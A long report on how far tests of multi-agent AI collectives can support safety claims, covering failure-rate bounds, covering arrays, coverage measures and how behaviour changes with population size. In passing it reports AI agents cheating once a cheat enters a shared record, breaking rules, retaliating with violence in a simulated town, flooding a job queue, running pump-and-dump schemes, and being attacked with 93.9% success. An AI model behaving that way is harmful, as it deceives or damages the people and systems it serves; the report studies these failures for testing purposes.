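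A clean record is also weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a record should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. After 520 clean tests, the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14 if that rate is 1%, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it is 1 in 1,000. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds.

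Real test programmes usually find some failures, and testers then want to know how many kinds they have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will trigger a new kind of failure. Testers can update this bound as results come in and stop testing once it is low enough. Like the 3/n rule, the basic method assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

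### Older arguments from software engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A test of one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure. A test of 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

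The two NASA researchers also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

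Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make few decisions and that testers can run much faster than real time. A program that received one input a month and took a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. Some collectives have a little of this advantage. If sellers changed their prices once a day, a 1,000-round market would represent almost three years of trading but take only days to simulate.

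Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program work. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is one half. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million must more or less believe the program will run that long before the test begins, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other evidence.

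These arguments are about extreme reliability and don't make a target of 1 in 10,000 hopeless. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, and faster computers had already moved it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

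Simulation makes many runs practical, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the simulator and the check that decides whether a run has failed may not be trustworthy. If the check misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and extra runs will not reveal the fault in the check.

### When the runs are not independent or representative

The 3/n rule fails if the runs share a hidden cause. All five towns in Emergence World received the same schedule of news and weather. If a tester repeated one town 100 times with that schedule, and a news story determined whether the agents turned violent, the 100 runs would amount to one observation. Similarly, if something common to each batch decided the outcome, 30,000 runs in 300 batches could count as only 300 observations, which would raise the bound from 0.01% to 1%.

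*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. Developers often split such a task into steps and test each step separately. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent gets one try at each and succeeds 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the agent completes the task once in 10,000 campaigns. But suppose the successes come from a hidden condition that is present in 1% of campaigns and makes every attempt succeed. The agent then completes the task once in 100 campaigns, although fresh tests of the separate steps give the same 1% in both cases. In a collective whose agents all share a model, a weakness in that model could have the same effect.

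Memory can also reduce the number of attempts that test results cover. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task in which the agent fails all ten tests at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results cover only ten attempts. Agents that keep a shared record of what worked, as in Vaid's experiments, may be closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, which the test itself cannot check.

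The tests must also match the conditions of use. Suppose a collective fails half the time with one agent mix, which appears in 1 in 20,000 test runs but 1 in 10 deployments. Almost half the time, 30,000 test runs would show no failures, yet 5% of deployments would fail. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

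### Making the space smaller

The counts include each configuration separately, but many may behave in much the same way. If so, a tester could try far fewer. Several arguments could be made that configurations behave alike, and each needs its own evidence.

Symmetry reduces the number of configurations the most. If it doesn't matter which agent has which role, 1,048,576 assignments reduce to 286 mixes. If the agents are fully interchangeable, the 35 trillion networks of ten agents reduce to about 12 million distinct shapes. To justify these reductions, a tester should keep the mix fixed, move the models between roles and check that the outcomes stay the same.

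Akkil and colleagues report that rule-breaking depended on an agent's model and not its role. In their example, the risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. This suggests that the model matters, but the role was the same in both towns, so the comparison can't show that the role doesn't matter. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had different roles and broke rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. Chance or personal history could explain some of that spread, but the spread gives little reason to treat roles as interchangeable. The order in which agents act may matter too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that a group's output can vary dramatically when the order changes.

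A tester can also drop factors that have no effect. In EAIR's incident review, the reporter's job title seemed to matter much less than the reporter's power over the reviewer. But failing to find an effect in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none. To measure the difference between two failure rates near 10% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 280 runs of each version, and the experiment on title and power had 48 runs in total. The tester also has to repeat the comparison in several settings, since a factor may matter only in combination with another. Software testers use designs called covering arrays to try every combination of a few factors without trying every combination of all of them.

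The third possibility is that behaviour changes smoothly, so similar configurations give similar results. A tester could then run a few configurations and estimate the rest with a surrogate model. If mixed markets always behaved like the average of their component models, four single-model tests would predict the results of all 35 of Lee's mixes. Lee found no statistically significant exception, but could easily have missed one with 20 runs per mix.

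Littlewood and Strigini warned against assuming that software behaves smoothly, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Prices in the markets that Keppo and colleagues ran were not smooth either. They rose when a third seller joined and fell when a fourth did. Akkil and colleagues suggest that outcomes cluster into a few types, which would also simplify testing, but their own summary labels each of the five towns differently. Better evidence would come from predicting the results of untested configurations and then testing them, especially where two neighbouring results differ sharply.

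A developer that controls every agent can simply test the configuration it plans to use, as Reid and colleagues advise, and deploy no other. Showing that this configuration fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs without a failure, instead of 31 billion. The developer then has to make sure that nobody adds an agent, swaps a model or opens a new channel after the test. No single company can guarantee that in a marketplace where each seller brings its own agent.

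## What could a coverage figure measure?

A tester who cannot fix the configuration in advance has to test a sample of configurations and report how much it covers. Programmers have long measured coverage as the share of a program's lines of code that their tests run. A collective has no obvious equivalent of a line of code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a set of tests is complete, and that developers rely on project-specific judgements.

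Without a standard for what to count, a tester can report almost any coverage percentage. The same five towns in Emergence World covered 100% of the four models, 30% of the ways to put two models in two roles, and 0.0005% of the possible role assignments. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester says what it is a percentage of.

### Combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all combinations of settings for t factors that appear in at least one test. A factor is anything the tester can set, such as which model fills a role. If t is 2, the tester wants every pair of settings from two different factors to occur together in some test.

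Each run contains many pairs, so a few well-chosen runs can cover all of them. Suppose a team has four roles, and either of two models, A and B, can fill each one. There are 16 possible assignments and 24 pairs to cover, because there are six pairs of roles and four ways to fill each. Five runs are enough:

| Run | Buyer | Seller | Auditor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | B |
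| 3 | B | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | A | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | A |

Any two columns contain each of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB at least once, which makes the table a covering array. But the table leaves out the team in which all four agents run on model B, which may be the team a company plans to deploy.

Emergence World has ten roles and four models. The roles form 45 pairs, and each pair can be assigned models in 16 ways, which gives 720 possible pairings, such as a scientist on Claude with a mediator on Grok. Each town contains 45 pairings, so five towns can cover at most 225. The five towns that were run covered 217, because eight pairings in the mixed town put both agents on the same model and so repeated pairings from the single-model towns. Together, the towns covered all 180 pairings in which both agents share a model, but only 37 of the 540 (7%) in which the models differ.

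A covering array does much better for a modest number of extra runs. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2019) lists the smallest known arrays for up to ten factors. For ten factors with four settings each, 24 runs cover every pair, and any design that covers them all needs at least 19. The table shows how the number of runs grows when the tester wants to cover larger combinations.

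| Roles considered together | Combinations | Most that five towns can cover | Runs in the smallest listed array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 31% | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 7.8% | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 2.0% | 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 0.5% | 2,044 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 0.1% | 11,197 |

At 15 days per town, 24 runs one after another would take about a year. Covering every six-way combination would take about 460 years, and running every assignment would take 43,000 years.

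The case for testing only small combinations comes from records of ordinary software faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. If every failure depends on at most t factors, testing all combinations of t factors is as good as testing everything. The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn works, has since extended the count to thousands of failure reports, and NIST's *Our Research Program* still gives six as the maximum.

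In these records, only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices came with enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs would have caught 97% of those 109, but the faults that nobody could reconstruct may well have been the complicated ones. Testing all pairs also did less well on a NASA program that planned spacecraft operations without human help, the nearest thing in the data to an AI agent. It found over 80% of some kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interface.

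### Do collective failures need only a few factors?

Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs take few distinct values. Collectives usually fail the first condition, because agents remember what others did to them, and often the second, because a prompt can be worded in any way. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image-recognition and similar systems, treats the finding that failures depend on only a few factors as an assumption of its method, and it is safest to do the same for collectives.

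Several known collective failures depend on few factors. One accepted cheat in a shared record was enough to make most of Vaid's agents cheat, and in EAIR's incident review the main cause was probably the reporter's power over the reviewer. But the researchers found these failures by varying one or two factors at a time, which is a bad way to find failures that depend on more. Nobody seems to have made a tally like Kuhn and colleagues' for collectives.

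Some failures require many agents. Suppose a harmful proposal reaches Emergence World's 70% approval threshold only when at least seven of the ten agents run on one particular model. Of the 1,048,576 possible role assignments, 3,676 (0.35%) meet that condition. Twenty-four runs chosen at random would have about an 8% chance of including such an assignment, and a pairwise covering array isn't guaranteed to include one either. A single run with all ten agents on that model would reveal the problem.

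So the tester's choice of factors can matter more than the size of the array. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes the general point that how a tester divides a test into factors determines what the array guarantees. In the voting example, the failure involves seven factors if each role is a factor, but only one if the tester adds a factor for how many agents run on the model (with settings such as none, a few, most and all). A sensible plan for a collective would combine a covering array over roles with group-level factors like this one, and include every team whose agents all run on the same model.

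Randomness increases the number of runs needed. Kuhn and colleagues could assume that the right combination of conditions always triggers the fault, but a pair of models might cause trouble in only one run out of five. The tester then needs 14 runs containing that pair to have a 95% chance of seeing the trouble. Repeating the whole 24-run array 14 times, for a total of 336 runs, would guarantee at least that chance for each of the 720 pairings.

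### Situations that arise during a run

People who test self-driving cars use a different denominator, a stated set of situations. Situation coverage is the share of these that the vehicle has faced in tests. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) justifies the measure with the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If the car's programmers never thought of this, no code or written requirement deals with it, so tests could cover all the code and every requirement without including it. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a program records how often each situation has come up in a driving simulator and generates the next batch to fill the gaps.

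A tester might describe an agent's situation in a simulated town by whether a neighbour last helped, ignored or attacked it, whether it is short of energy, and whether anyone is watching. These three features give 12 possible situations. In the all-Claude town, no agent attacked another, so at least four of the 12 never occurred and coverage was at most 67%. Measuring coverage this way would have pointed to the gap that hid Kade's retaliation, which counting models or roles could not do.

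The method depends on someone choosing the right features. Under the list above, the first fire at Kade's home would have counted as covering an attack, although Kade retaliated only after the second fire.

Situations are also harder to arrange in a collective than on a road. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes a situation partly as the layout of the scene before the simulation starts, which the tester can set. In a town, the important situations come from what the agents do to one another. A tester can script a neighbour to commit arson and see how an agent responds, but this doesn't measure how often real neighbours would commit it.

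### Lists of interactions, behaviours and risks

Most recent proposals for groups of language model agents measure coverage against a list of things that should happen at least once. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) builds the list from the program that defines the workflow. Its main example is an airline's customer service desk with three agents and two tools. The list has 13 items: each of the three agents acts, both permitted uses of a tool occur, the tests probe all four forbidden uses, and all four possible handovers between agents occur.

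This list is short because it counts each connection separately. A workflow with 12 agents and 12 tools has only 167 items. For ten small workflows, Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write requests to trigger each item, with up to five attempts per item. The requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. Most of those they missed needed a chain of handovers or involved agents with overlapping jobs. The requests triggered 23 of 248 forbidden tool calls. The other 225 are hard to interpret, because the restriction may have held or the requests may have given the agents too little reason to make the call.

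Even these basic checks would improve on current practice. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined where agent programs branch based on a model's output. Among the 98 branch conditions that coordinate agents, the projects' existing tests fully covered 14 and never reached 62.

But a complete list of connections gives little information about what passes through them. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return garbled data, an agent sometimes turned the data into a plausible answer, and the test still passed because the agent had called the right tool without crashing. They say that full coverage does not guarantee safety. Sellers who collude through their posted prices would also pass, because posting a price is a permitted use of a tool.

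Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, try to count behaviour as well as connections. A language model reads a program's source code and lists what each agent might do and the valid orders in which the agents can act. Coverage is the share of each list that occurs in testing. In one program, four agents write, voice, illustrate and assemble a short video. A single successful run covers 100% of the valid orders if the program fixes the sequence, but there are two valid orders if the voice actor and the illustrator can swap places.

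On 16 small open-source programs, FLARE covered 96.9% of the valid orders and 91.4% of the listed behaviours, and reported 56 failures besides crashes. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model behind the tool, coverage fell to 90.6% and 81.6%, but reported failures rose to 67. They attribute the rise to Gemini reading the logs more carefully. The model also writes the lists, so the two sets of percentages probably have different denominators and can't be used to judge which version tested more thoroughly.

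A bigger problem for safety testing is that the figure counts only interactions on the list. FLARE does add a few known anomalies, such as agents that keep talking after the job is done, but emergent behaviour is by definition hard to list in advance. A tester who relies on such a list could reach 100% coverage without knowing that the agents were also doing something else.

Lists of known risks have the same weakness. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search the research literature for risks, attack methods and settings, then combines them into 1,600 test cases in 124 risk categories. The tests find many failures, and the average attack success rate reached 93.9% when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and the results from tools. However, a risk gets its own category only after five papers or attack scenarios support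 it, which keeps out noise but delays the addition of new risks. When agents flooded Anthropic's job queue with 2.4 million requests, for example, that kind of failure would have needed four more examples to get a category. The tests also cover single agents, so collectives would need a comparable list of their own.

### Weighting by expected use

All these figures count a rare case as much as a common one. The alternative is to weight each configuration by how often it is likely to occur in deployment:

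weighted coverage = sum of the expected shares of use of all tested configurations

In the earlier example of a team with four roles and two models, suppose 90% of customers run model B in every role, and the five teams in the covering array together account for 5% of use. The array then has 100% pair coverage but 5% weighted coverage. Also testing the team with model B in every role would raise weighted coverage to 95%.

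*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, has a simpler measure along these lines. One of its five coverage figures is the share of models tested, out of those the agent should support. The paper notes that some kinds of coverage may matter more than others. It combines the five figures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. The result is zero if any figure is zero, but otherwise the root softens the effect of a low score. A test programme that tried half of the models and had perfect scores on everything else would get 87%.

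Of these measures, only weighted coverage leads directly to a failure rate. Suppose the tested configurations make up 95% of expected use, and 300 clean runs drawn in proportion to that use put their failure rate below 1%. If nothing is known about the remaining 5%, every run there could fail, so the overall failure rate could be almost 6%. More runs of the same configurations could not bring that upper limit below 5%. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 on this basis, a tester would need to cover more than 99.99% of expected use or have good reason to think the untested configurations behave like the tested ones.

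The usage weights are hard to find, and a seller in a marketplace could only guess them. They also don't measure harm. A configuration with 0.1% of the use could cause most of the damage, especially if an attacker sets it up on purpose, in which case its past frequency doesn't predict how often it will occur.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Researchers who test neural networks have already tried a coverage measure, called neuron coverage. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If 800 of a network's 1,000 neurons exceed the threshold during testing, coverage is 80%.

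*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure and presented it as a much better guide to thoroughness than the share of code executed. The paper also showed that raising coverage made the generated test inputs more varied. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes finer versions that other researchers soon added, which recorded how strongly each neuron responded or which neurons responded most.

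Later evaluations, summarised in *D-Score* (2023), found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and that their inputs looked less natural. Yan and colleagues found that a method that aimed for coverage uncovered fewer defects than one that used the network's gradients to search directly for inputs it would get wrong. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated that work and got the same result. But they also found that retraining the network on the gradient method's results did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found, so some of those defects seem to have been of a different kind.

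A coverage figure for collectives could go wrong in the same way. A tester rewarded for covering more pairings or situations may fill the gaps with strange configurations that nobody would deploy, and the percentage will rise even if testing them reveals nothing.

Testers can find this out by comparing coverage with failures in cases where the complete results are known. *M³-Test* does this by running a complete library of tests and then checking which failures a smaller set would have found. The same is possible for small collectives. Four roles and four models give 256 possible assignments, and 16 of them can cover all 96 pairings. Running every assignment 20 times, as Lee did with each mix, would take 5,120 runs. The results would show how many of the failures those 16 assignments catch, and whether 16 chosen at random would catch as many.

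## Does a small test population behave like a large one?

Many collectives will have more members in deployment than in tests. Conclusions from a test of 24 agents would safely extend to 2,400 if the larger population behaved like 100 copies of the smaller one. The pricing markets give a reason to doubt this, because one more seller could raise or lower prices. Other researchers have varied the number of agents much more widely, mostly in games simple enough to simulate with thousands of players.

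### Agreeing on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions arise without a leader. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns its partner's choice, and it remembers its last five encounters. The prompt describes a two-player game without mentioning a wider population, yet the whole population usually ends up using the same word.

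Neither word is correct, but models may favour one. An agent's individual preference is the probability that it picks each word before it has any memories. The collective preference is the share of runs in which the whole population settles on each word.

Simulating thousands of agents with repeated calls to a language model would cost too much, so Flint and colleagues replaced the model with a table of its choice probabilities. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents can use either word. An agent that remembers up to five encounters is in one of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word at the start of its answer. A simulated agent looks up its current state in the table and picks a word at random with those probabilities.

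The researchers checked this shortcut in two ways. For one model and one pair of words, they compared each of 64 entries in the table with 1,000 ordinary answers. Four entries differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. They also ran populations of real language model agents for three combinations of model and word pair, and the collective preferences closely matched those in the simulation.

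The main experiments covered eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All agents in a population used the same model. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen the agents' individual preference, create a preference where they had none, or reverse the one they had. For example, the four models had almost the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but the Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and the GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

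The effect of size also depended on the model and the words.

| Population | Effect of size |
|---|---|
| Llama, "short" or "tall" | Even two agents always settle on the same one of the two words |
| Llama, "straight" or "gay" | Single agents prefer "straight", but populations of six or more prefer "gay" |
| GPT-4o, "White" or "African" | The share of runs ending on "African" rises from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing sizes |
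| Qwen, "Black" or "White" | The result still varies between runs with around 10,000 agents |
| Llama, "old" or "young" and "less" or "more" | Small populations agree, but large ones often never do |

A tester who ran five Llama agents would have missed the reversal that appears with six. With a small GPT-4o population, the tester would have seen both results and might have reported a failure rate of 63% or 37%, depending on which word counted as the failure. In a large population, the rate would be 100% or zero.

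In the published version of the study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) state that this kind of bias does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. A population that reverses its members' preference for a word has not necessarily done any harm. The result shows how interaction can change a preference, but it is little evidence of how often deployed agents will fail. The published version also includes a richer game in which agents give short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still developed a collective preference that grew stronger with population size, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals also occur in this game.

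### Why chance matters less in a large population

Flint and colleagues explain these results with a mean-field model, which follows the shares of the population in each state and ignores individual agents:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, and dx_k/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The term −x_k represents agents leaving state k, since an encounter normally changes an agent's memory. The double sum represents agents entering state k. In it, x_i x_j is the chance that a random pair consists of an agent in state i and one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that their encounter moves the first agent into state k. The values of P_k(i, j) come from the table of choice probabilities. Each of the 1,365 states has its own equation of this form.

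The population stops changing when as many agents enter each state as leave it. This usually happens when everyone uses the same word and remembers nothing else. The researchers checked whether each of the two agreements is stable, meaning that a few dissenters would soon return to the common word. If only one is stable, a large population reaches it. If both are stable, the outcome depends on the starting point, which is almost the same for all large populations with the same model. For Llama's "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, which explains why large populations keep switching between the words.

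The equation describes an infinitely large population, in which random choices average out, so it does not include the number of agents. In a small population, a few early matches on one word can lead every agent to adopt it. Above a critical population size, these early matches no longer change the result. The equation gives the outcome for a large population, but the researchers had to simulate many population sizes to find the critical one.

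City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, said in its announcement that the number of agents at which the change happens depends on the model and the decision. Testers therefore can't rely on one minimum population size for every collective.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, each agent knows only what its recent partners chose. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) showed that agents behave differently when they can see the whole population. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. The software repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked it to choose again. After an average of ten choices per agent, groups of 50 running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo had reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5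 Turbo had not reached it in any.

For nearly all the models, one formula describes the probability that an agent picks the first opinion:

P(m) = (1/2)[tanh(βm) + 1]

The lead m is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

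Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, an agent ignores the others and picks the first opinion half the time. If β is 1, it picks it about 60% of the time, which roughly reproduces the existing split. If β is 3, it picks it about 77% of the time and the majority grows. A lasting majority therefore requires β to be above 1.

Full agreement requires a higher β. In a unanimous group, each agent breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters per round. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

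De Marzo and colleagues found that, for most models, β fell as the group grew, while the required β rose. The critical population size is the size at which the two are equal. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree and split into smaller groups, and a group of 25 then agreed quickly.

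The critical size means something different in each game. A large population almost always reaches the same agreement in the naming game but fails to agree at all in De Marzo and colleagues' game. Whether failing to agree is a safety problem depends on the task. A team that can't agree may get nothing done. But AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press notice about the published version of De Marzo and colleagues' work, warns that agents can also agree completely on a wrong decision.

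### Is the limit in the group or in the model?

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that this critical size depends on how well a model judges proportions. The models recognized a 75% majority however long the list was, but some followed a slight majority less reliably as the list grew. When Itkin added the number of agents on each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling with group size. Two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, judged the proportions perfectly without these counts and had no critical size.

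This is good evidence that the way the software presents the other agents' opinions can create or remove a size limit, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o can't perceive the proportions. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues had also found no major decline in performance on simple counting tasks as length increased. A better explanation may be that the model can identify the majority when asked to, but does not always do so when choosing an opinion.

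Estimates of the critical size also disagree. Itkin puts it at around 900 agents for GPT-4o, more than ten times De Marzo and colleagues' figure. Itkin looked for the size at which β falls to 1, while De Marzo and colleagues used the higher level needed for full agreement. Itkin also says the method overestimates β in small groups, and he does not claim to match the earlier numbers.

A newer study found almost the opposite trend. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political. They added a bias h to the formula to represent the model's own preference:

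P(m) = (1/2){tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A supplementary test covered three models on three opinion pairs, in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. The majority force stayed the same or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to shrink.

These trends matter because a strong majority force can hold a group to a position that its members would not otherwise choose. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, moved towards "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. According to the formula, a group can get stuck like this if its bias against the majority is below 0.27 when β is 2, or below 0.43 when β is 3. If β holds steady and the bias shrinks as groups grow, a large group can get stuck on questions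 where a small one would return to its own preference.

The researchers tested the formula on all nine models, using 20 opinion pairs per model. They started each group with 95% of agents holding the opinion that the model did not favour. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck on that opinion from those on which they recovered.

The 2024 and 2026 studies used different models and different opinions, so we can't tell which difference changed the trend. Itkin's results suggest that the models matter, since the models that kept a steady majority force were mostly newer. So a critical size measured for one model may not exist for its successor.

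### How many harmful agents can a population tolerate?

A tester may also want to know how many bad agents it takes to cause a failure in an otherwise sound population. If 5 out of 100 are enough, the number needed in a population of 2,000 could be 5, 100 (the same 5%) or something else.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared six population sizes in a simulated financial market where agents trade and exchange messages. Harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to raise its price. A 30-day run counted as a collapse if harmful information spread widely and either the price became severely distorted or trading came under severe strain. The study included twelve runs at each share of harmful agents.

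| Population | Harmful share at which half the runs collapse | Harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | about 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Someone who tested 100 agents and assumed that the same share would apply to 2,000 would have put the limit at 94 harmful agents, more than twice the true figure. Assuming the same number instead of the same share would have put it at 5, which is far too low.

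Across the six population sizes, the critical share fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.22). If this trend continued to 20,000 agents, the critical share would be about 1.3%, or between 1.1% and 1.6% given the uncertainty in the exponent. This is a guess, because 20,000 agents is ten times the largest population the researchers ran.

By contrast, doubling the population while holding the number of harmful agents fixed reduced the severity of the disruption by about 42%. Both results are correct, but the earlier one is more relevant if a fixed share of users will deploy harmful agents, and this one if one attacker can afford a fixed number.

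Doubling the average number of connections lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents follow social information more closely hardly changed it. A small test with realistic agents but too few connections could therefore make a population look safer than it is.

This trend seems to come mainly from the simulated market and network. Most of the agents follow programmed rules, and only a small quota run on a language model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the critical share still fell, from 4.75% with 100 agents to 3.0% with 1,000. It also fell with each of five other language models in the quota. A population of only language model agents might behave differently. The trend also depends on the type of attack. In a scenario based on wash trading, where agents create false trading volume, no run collapsed even with 12% harmful agents.

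In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), some agents in a naming game always use the same word and try to replace the one everyone else uses. The critical share of such agents, the minimum needed to succeed, could rise or fall as the population grew, depending on the model and the words, before settling at a stable value. Testing several sizes can show whether a population has reached that stable range, which testing a single size can't do.

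Tests with agents that carry out long tasks have covered a narrower range of population sizes. In Anthropic's tests, swarms of 10 to 80 agents built games together. If some critical share in such a swarm fell as slowly with size as it did in WolfSociety, it would drop by only 37% over that range, a change that could easily be missed with a few runs at each size.

### Using a cheaper model to predict untested sizes

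A surrogate model approximates the full agents using less computation. Flint and colleagues' probability table and mean-field equation are surrogates, and they made it possible to study populations far larger than anyone could run with real language models. It is less clear whether testers can rely on them for population sizes and networks that nobody has checked.

Itkin proposes a general method in which the tester collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from the language model, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to them, and uses the formula to simulate any number of agents on a laptop. The calls to DeepSeek's models for Itkin's whole study cost only a few dollars.

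Whether the recipe works depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, random differences between them average out, and the surrogate's error halves each time the population quadruples. If they react to their own community or neighbours, adding more agents may not help. Suppose agents share a post only if they see that more than 60% of their community has shared it. If half of the agents see a figure of 80% and the other half see 20%, half will share the post, but a surrogate that shows every agent the average of 50% predicts that none will.

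Itkin tested the recipe on eight published simulations, including EconAgent, an artificial economy in which each household decides how much to work and spend. EconAgent had reproduced two well-known economic patterns, one of which was Okun's law, which links lower unemployment to higher output. Itkin found that this pattern appeared even when simulated households decided whether to work by tossing a coin. It was built into the simulation's accounting, so a surrogate that reproduced it would have proved nothing about the agents. Testers should therefore run random agents before treating a match as evidence.

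The other pattern, a link between low unemployment and high inflation, did depend on the agents' decisions. The published correlation was −0.62, and a surrogate based on DeepSeek gave −0.67 when the prompt asked the model to reason. With other prompts and models, the surrogates gave correlations from −0.84 to +0.04, and a surrogate can only be as representative as the decisions used to fit it.

Itkin also used a surrogate to recreate the spread of the Valentine's Day party invitation in Smallville. The invitation reached an average of 11.4 of the 25 agents, compared with 13 in the original. But Itkin didn't have the original network of acquaintances, and the result ranged from about 7 to 19 depending on how many acquaintances Itkin assumed each agent had.

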